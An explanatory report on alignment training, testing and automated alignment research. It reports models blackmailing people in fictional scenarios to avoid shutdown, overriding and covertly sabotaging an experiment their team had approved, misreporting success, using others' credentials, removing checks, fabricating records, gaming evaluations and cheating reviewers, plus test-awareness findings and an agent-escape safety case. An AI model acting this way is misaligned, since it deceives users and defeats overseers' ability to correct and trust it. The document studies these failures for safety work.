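The most direct way to train for good conduct is to reward it during RL. The developer first writes down what it wants. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior it intends for its models. The model then attempts tasks, and a grader, usually another AI model, compares its conduct with the developer's document and adjusts the score.

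Pachocki says this training works very well in the average case but depends on which situations it covers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face never tried to trick people into helping them, a limit that carried over from training. But they did attack computers outside their task, which went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

Anthropic found a similar gap after its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behavior largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the same training conversations, scores on the scenarios improved faster. The tools were no help with the requests, so the variety itself seems to have helped.

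This kind of training requires judging every attempt, which takes computing power, and the judgments have to be right. Kutasov and colleagues used their existing preference model, which scores how good an answer is, to choose training examples for ethical dilemmas. This gave worse results than using a language model told exactly what to look for. They think the preference model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in these situations.

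### Shaping what the model learns from text

A developer can also change what a model expects an AI to be like. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which AIs deceive and threaten people. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on these stories and continues the scenario as if it were a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

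They therefore trained models on synthetic documents that discuss Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations, including the character's thoughts. Training on a large, well-made collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training a model on documents can also change what it learns from later examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on examples in which it declines to delete a customer's files. The model could learn to respect the owner's wishes or to never delete anything. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on documents about the intended behavior after pretraining but before this kind of fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

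The documents are fairly cheap to produce, because a model writes them and the experiments used only tens of millions of tokens. The method gives the developer less control than a reward does. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work. They also found that a model may give different answers when asked what Claude believes and what the model itself believes. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so a model can learn facts about a character without fully adopting it.

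Pachocki's main worry is that a model with good values can learn motivated reasoning if a developer later trains it hard enough on very difficult objectives, bending its principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably contributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

Anthropic's evidence only partly answers him. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small model with RL, and the benefits of the constitution documents survived. But they used RL tasks aimed at harmlessness, the kind most likely to preserve good behavior. They do not claim their methods would stop a model from gaming tests in an environment that rewards doing so. A stricter trial would be to train the same models at length on hard programming problems with flawed tests, then repeat the measurements.

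Developers combine the two methods. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the makeup of its pretraining data to how its behavior was graded in RL.

### An experiment against scheming

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Punishing a model for scheming may only teach it to hide the scheming better, as can happen when training penalizes suspicious reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, published an attempt to avoid this by teaching models the principles behind the rule against scheming.

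OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, because a hidden agenda is hard to observe. It includes a short specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception, even when other instructions call for them. A model that is unsure whether something counts as either must assume that it does, and a model that can't comply must refuse and tell a person. The specification also rules out excuses such as an unfamiliar situation or a greater good.

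The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read the specification and reason about it before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The trained models quoted the specification's principles while they worked. To test whether the models had learned more than the training examples, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

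The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measurements use different methods, so the sizes of the reductions aren't directly comparable, but a user would still have met deception in about one in seven of these conversations. (The developers had chosen prompts likely to provoke it.)

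Evaluation awareness may explain part of the difference. After training, the models recognized tests more often. When the researchers edited the models' reasoning, removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and inserting such remarks made them rarer. Some of the thirtyfold reduction therefore probably came from models recognizing the test and would not carry over to real work, but nobody knows how much.

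The experiment also depended on readable reasoning, both to detect the awareness and to see whether the models were using the specification. If it were repeated on a model like Astra, which writes less reasoning and has more control over what it writes, the results would be harder to interpret.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's 2026 results give more detail on which training examples work. Kutasov and colleagues used honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In these, Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers trained copies of the model on different data and averaged the misconduct rates.

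| Additional training data | Amount | Misconduct in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with explained reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

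Training on thousands of examples of correct behavior had little effect until the examples included the reasons for that behavior. A set of advice conversations worked as well as a honeypot set with 28 times as much text, even though in the advice conversations the user faced the dilemma and the assistant had no tools. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the misconduct rate was higher, at 19%.

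The advice data also makes the result easier to judge. A model trained on near copies of a test may pass it without having improved in general, which can make the test less useful as a warning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original scenarios, and Anthropic has used these techniques in its production models since then. A year earlier, models across the industry had failed such tests. Researchers now tend to find less obvious failures. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, an AI agent at a research lab had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and its team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one case, it reported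 success after making the experiment meaningless.

Only one of the other 11 models acted covertly, and only once, but most of them sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in seven and Claude Opus 4.7 in two. Open interference is less dangerous because the team can reverse it. It still shows that a model's ethical concerns can lead it to override the people it works for, so a developer who strengthens a model's values also has to teach it which ways of acting on them are acceptable.

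### Four kinds of test

In December 2026, OpenAI said it tests alignment through fixed evaluations, observation during training and real use, replays of earlier work, and audits by AI agents.

A fixed evaluation is a set of tasks, with written criteria, that developers give to each new model. OpenAI creates one when it finds a new kind of failure. Those for its GPT-6.2 models check whether agents get around explicit prohibitions, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorized requests from other agents or break rules in the Model Spec. Because the tasks stay the same, these evaluations are good at showing whether a known problem has returned. They can't find a problem nobody has thought of, and models may recognize the tests. Results also depend on how closely the tests resemble the training data. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card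 to explain which alignment evaluations it had built after training.

Observation covers a far wider range of situations. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misconduct at each stage of RL training, so staff can notice new kinds of misconduct and change or pause the run. It then monitors employees' agents to see how they behave in real work. But OpenAI's researchers use agents differently from a law firm or a hospital, so a clean record inside the company may not predict behavior elsewhere. Observation also reveals failures only after they have happened.

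Replays are meant to predict such failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of real conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying details, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders count the misconduct in these responses to forecast how often it will occur after release. The same graders later examine real traffic to check the forecast.

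The researchers tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For types of misconduct that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in seven. For the GPT-5.4 release, replays were more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories with changes that large. Across all 20 categories, they were more accurate in only 11 and no more accurate on average. Replays are therefore most useful for spotting large changes.

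One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Some models used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. They mainly blame differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers can fix. The forecasts also leave out business customers and conversations with attached files. The graders for misaligned behavior read the model's reasoning, so they may miss more of it as the reasoning becomes less informative.

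Agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to chance. A stronger model might still notice flaws that this one missed.

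Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in replays, GPT-5.6 Sol got around restrictions and took disapproved actions far more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute numbers were low. Evidently, alignment can get worse from one release to the next even when the company measures it.

Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay or too dangerous to wait for. In adversarial auditing, an AI agent changes a task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds and adjusts its next attempt. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. After confirming such a finding, OpenAI turns it into a fixed evaluation.

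An audit can show that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Lynch and colleagues found their scenarios with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and developed the lab scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's lower rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. An audit that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the auditor may not have been skilled or persistent enough.

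### How often models recognize a test

Testers can look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by asking the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. The two methods can give very different results, because a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both a model's ability and its tendency to distinguish tests from real use. It also uses simulations to test whether a model working as a research assistant would sabotage safety research.

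OpenAI also measures metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. A model can do this without deciding whether it is being tested, and its guesses may be wrong. Williams and colleagues measured all three in GPT-5.2. For the direct question, they gave the finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model.

| Source of the transcripts | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning showed metagaming |
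|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The separate copy recognized nearly every conventional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Replayed chats looked almost exactly like real ones, which is a strong reason to use them. The copy mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, including some from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

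Models began to remark spontaneously on being tested fairly recently. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recalled first seeing such remarks in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much more strongly in o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, traces part of the behavior in o3 to RL meant only to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. During that RL, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming increased even in tests where the reasoning did not get longer. A likely reason for the rise is that thinking about the grader helps a model score well on many kinds of task.

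Later training, including alignment training, did not reliably remove metagaming. The researchers compared o3 near the end of its capabilities training with the version OpenAI released. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it, such as not being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

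A third test tempted the model to falsify a log. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The alignment training may have worked as intended, or the model may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader while still acting on them. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

Falling rates in newer models are ambiguous for the same reason. Forkast reports that Apollo found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have suspected tests less often, or only mentioned its suspicions less often. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

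The same uncertainty affects the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, examines runs in which the models behaved correctly but their reasoning suggested they did so to appear aligned. In a honeypot based on ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, this was rarer in Astra than in Sol. But among the runs with metagaming, the rates were almost equal, at about 6.8% for Astra and 6.9% for Sol, and Astra's rate was higher in all the other reported evaluations. These percentages are small and do not show that Astra is worse aligned. They also count only what a model wrote down, which makes them a less complete measure for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI says in its amended system card that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

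Tests don't always set a lower limit on misconduct, because a model that suspects a test can behave worse than it does in production. OpenAI found that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This may depend partly on what the model thought the test was for. A model might try to get past a warning it takes for an obstacle in a puzzle, but stop at the same warning on a customer's system. OpenAI also noted in its earlier metagaming study that a model can correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

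Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the test results. The tests are still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in production. A builder choosing between two models can give some weight to their scores, but should estimate the actual failure rate from replays and real use.

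### What zero failures can establish

Even a perfectly realistic test leaves statistical uncertainty. Suppose a model goes through n independent trials without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

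p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the model then handled a million tasks a day, it could still fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million failure-free trials.

In Lynch and colleagues' lab scenario, ten models did nothing covert in 20 runs each. The formula gives an upper bound of 15% on each model's rate of covert action (the exact figure is 14%). Pooling the 200 runs gives 1.5%, but that applies only to the average of the ten models, and one of them could be much worse. Large samples can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million would miss it about 90% of the time, and a clean result would only show that the rate was below about three in a million. They suggest sampling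 more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for this.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times, the 3,000 trials give an apparent bound of 0.1%. But if the model's behavior depends almost entirely on the scenario, the repetitions add little information, and the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%.

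It also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials but recognizes 99% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that state is about 10%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real sessions, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 10%, or 9.5%. That is 95 times the 0.1% bound that 3,000 clean trials seemed to establish.

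More trials of the same kind don't show how a model will behave under a condition that none of them includes. If no test gave the model access to a company's payment system, the developer can't use its clean record to put an upper limit on how often it will misuse that access. The developer can add the missing condition to the tests, or introduce it gradually under close monitoring. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, restricting its use for an initial period before making it widely available to employees as a coding agent.

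## Using AI systems to do alignment research

Building realistic tests, writing training data and working out why a fix failed take a lot of researchers' time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions in alignment than people to pursue them. If AI systems speed up only the work of making models more capable, alignment will fall behind, so developers want to use them for alignment research too.

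The plan to use AI for alignment research predates the systems that might carry it out. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. The team meant to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike has since co-authored the study by Wen and colleagues. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asks whether language models could help align themselves.

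### Which steps a program can score

At its simplest, automated alignment research is a loop in which an agent proposes a method, trains a model with it, scores the result, checks for side effects, and uses what it learned to choose the next method.

| Step | Can a program score it? |
|---|---|
| Choose which failure to work on | No |
| Build a test for the failure | Partly; people must judge whether the test measures the right thing |
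| Propose a method | Only through its results |
| Train the model | Yes; the code either runs within the budget or doesn't |
| Score the model on the failure | Yes, if a good test exists |
| Check for side effects | Only for those that somebody thought to test |
| Check that the agent followed the rules | Partly; another model can read its code and reasoning |
| Decide whether the fix will hold in real use | No |

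An agent can repeat the training and scoring hundreds of times without help, so automation works best on failures that already have good tests.

### Agents that repaired ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents can mitigate ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. "Well-characterized" is an important qualification, because researchers had already built public benchmarks for all ten. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

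| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
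| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

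For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. One monitor checked the code against the rules and another checked that the paper matched the code. Training took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model.

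The agents could change the training method and the data. They could not use test data, copy behavior from Claude or another frontier model, or generate data with a model larger than the one they were training. Without these rules, an agent could have improved a small model by training it to imitate Claude. That approach would not help a developer whose newest model has no better-aligned model to imitate.

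Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimize. The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed 45 of the 60 percentage points between the starting score and 100%, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80%, 70% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not get a good score by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

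The researchers checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule can miss a real loss. On a 500-question test where a model scores about 60%, each interval extends about four points either way, so a model could lose eight points and still pass.

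Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. In audits with Petri, they reduced misconduct for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri result is the cleaner evidence, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which method to audit. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so builders who try this should put much of their effort into collecting several different tests for each failure.

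### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen's team implemented the ideas, ran three training runs for each and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

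The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best methods with an average of human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human idea, which would mean the best human idea closed between 60% and about 70% of the gap.

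Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents also chose their best result from about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. At least one human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero on only four of the seven failures. On those four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to pull ahead. Giving the humans the same number of scored attempts would be fairer, though expensive at the $150 an hour the study paid them.

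The method has drawn interest because agents cost less than human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 plus GPU time, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Chen and colleagues suggest having people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The agents mostly refined existing human ideas. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, but all the agents had read the same human-written literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey in a single sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

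### Cheating, and a test on a frontier model

Other models reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plan (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers included none of the cheating methods in their reported results.

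The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each suspected case, so the same model both did the research and checked it for cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A developer would have less reason to be confident with an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, which can conceal more.

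In a test closer to what developers would eventually need, Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. The agent could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

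Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison overstates the gain, because production training has to cover far more than ten failures. The agent also optimized against the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%, so the score may partly reflect skill at passing Petri audits. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on a general capability index where Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could align one far more capable than itself. The researchers did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, which is Pachocki's main worry about trained values.

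Several smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Wen and colleagues built agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. But Chen and colleagues cite that study as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. They also cite research in which consistency training, which trains a model to behave alike across similar prompts, reinforced existing misconduct.

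### Research questions without a score

Some alignment research has no benchmark to optimize, and agents have done much worse at open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model use and GPUs for experiments. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

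The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is probably due more to the task than to the model.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. They also began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect a shift in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no signal of the shift existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

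More feedback did not help the agents much. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. They don't know how much of AI research depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a known score. If most alignment work consists of improving a known score, their result matters less than it first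 seems.

### When a fix passes the test but doesn't work

The two rejected papers were plainly bad, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. A convincing paper with a hidden mistake would be more dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from cases where agents sabotage the research and cases where people and agents fail to find a solution and know it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could produce work with systematic errors that nobody notices, and a developer would then be confident in a model that is not aligned.

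If an AI agent trains a model to pass every deception benchmark, the model may become more honest, or it may only learn to avoid deception in conversations that resemble those benchmarks. A hidden test helps distinguish between these possibilities, but only for the situations it includes, and it becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between methods.

In its summary of the argument, UK AISI gives four reasons to expect more trouble with AI research than with human research. Optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experienced reviewers may not know where to look. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Agents that share an underlying model and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

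The first reason applies even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. If a reviewer catches 90% of flawed fixes, a team that submits one flawed fix has a 10% chance of getting it through. An agent that revises the fix and submits ten flawed versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but the agent keeps revising until the reviewer misses a flaw.

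Correct results can mislead too. If ten sound studies all rely on the same benchmark, safety assessors who count them as ten independent confirmations will be far too confident in their conclusions.

Human peer review is a weak safeguard. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Companies can also publicize successes without disclosing failed submissions. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a well-known system, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, though in that case the other two were disclosed.

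Developers can test their reviewers by planting errors in research code and counting how many the reviewers find, much as they estimate a monitor's recall. Chen and colleagues point to an existing benchmark of sabotaged research code that would suit this. Developers can also start with questions that an experiment or a mathematical proof can settle, and use the results to build better tools for checking the rest. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because planted errors may differ from the ones agents make and some important questions have no decisive experiment.

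### The dispute over relying on it

Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize any time soon without help from more powerful AI. He observes that past progress on alignment came from general AI progress. RL from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was key to early assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. Since he expects AI to do more of the research in any case, he wants to direct that work toward alignment and toward safety cases for more capable systems. OpenAI gives mathematics a lower priority because he considers automated alignment research more urgent.

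Pachocki writes in his essay that current training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Capability research usually has clear scores, while much of alignment research doesn't, so agents may learn to build stronger models before they learn to judge whether those models are safe. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, especially for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because studying them takes many long runs.

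Mowshowitz objects that an automated alignment researcher requires nearly the same advances as an AI that improves itself, so a company that builds one for safety will also have most of what it needs to build a self-improving AI.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Speaking for himself in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Developers hope AI systems will work out how to control it during an intelligence explosion, a period in which automated research rapidly accelerates itself. Christiano thinks such an explosion would make alignment harder and the consequences of failure worse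 (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). People would also have less time to check the AI systems' work, at the point when checking was most important.

In a series of lectures in November, Christiano called existing fixes promising but partial and said developers may need to slow down or stop. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis and colleagues, went further, telling Reed in an interview that he wants governments to slow frontier development now.

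Developers accept much of this. Anthropic calls its results early positive signals and warns that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which failures the next generation will have, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Pachocki, who also favors slowdowns, says that people must stay involved in the research.

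The remaining disagreement is whether developers should continue scaling in the expectation that agents will solve the harder problems in time. The experiments so far give developers good reason to use agents on failures they can already measure. They give much less reason to expect agents to solve the harder problems in time, since no published experiment has shown agents solving an alignment problem that people did not already know how to score.

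## Deciding whether the safeguards are good enough to continue

While the harder alignment problems remain unsolved, developers have to decide before every large training run and every release whether their existing safeguards are enough. No single test can settle this, because each covers only one part of the system under one set of conditions. Safety-critical industries combine such evidence in a safety case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on that practice for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to release. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), Pachocki thinks companies may need to slow down scaling once they can't confidently demonstrate that their systems are safe.

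### A safety case for one training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with RL on ten million programming tasks, in a cluster without internet access. Its main claim is that there is a less than 1% chance that an agent will escape and do serious damage before anyone stops it. The developer supports this claim with three others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
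|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the model tries to escape in at most one task in 100,000 | 300,000 realistic trials without an attempt | The model recognizes the trials as tests |
| Containment: at most 1% of attempts reach the internet | Attacks on the sandbox and network by the newest version of the model | An attacker finds an open route, or staff connect a new service that nobody has tested |
| Monitoring: staff stop at least 80% of escaped agents in time | Planted escapes, some of them at night and on weekends | The monitor skips part of the traffic, or staff see an alert and let the run continue |

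Multiplying the worst values that the claims allow gives the expected number of escaped agents that nobody stops in time:

10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2

If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The case therefore fails even if every supporting claim is true. To get below 1%, the developer would have to cut the expected number of escapes about twentyfold, for instance by showing that at most one escape attempt in 2,000 reaches the internet.

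Escapes may not be independent, since agents can share a method. Suppose instead that the cluster has a 1% chance of having a security hole, and that all 100 expected attempts would find it. The chance of an unstopped escape is then only about 1%, but around 20 agents would get out at once. The developer should therefore limit how many agents can escape together, as well as the probability of an escape.

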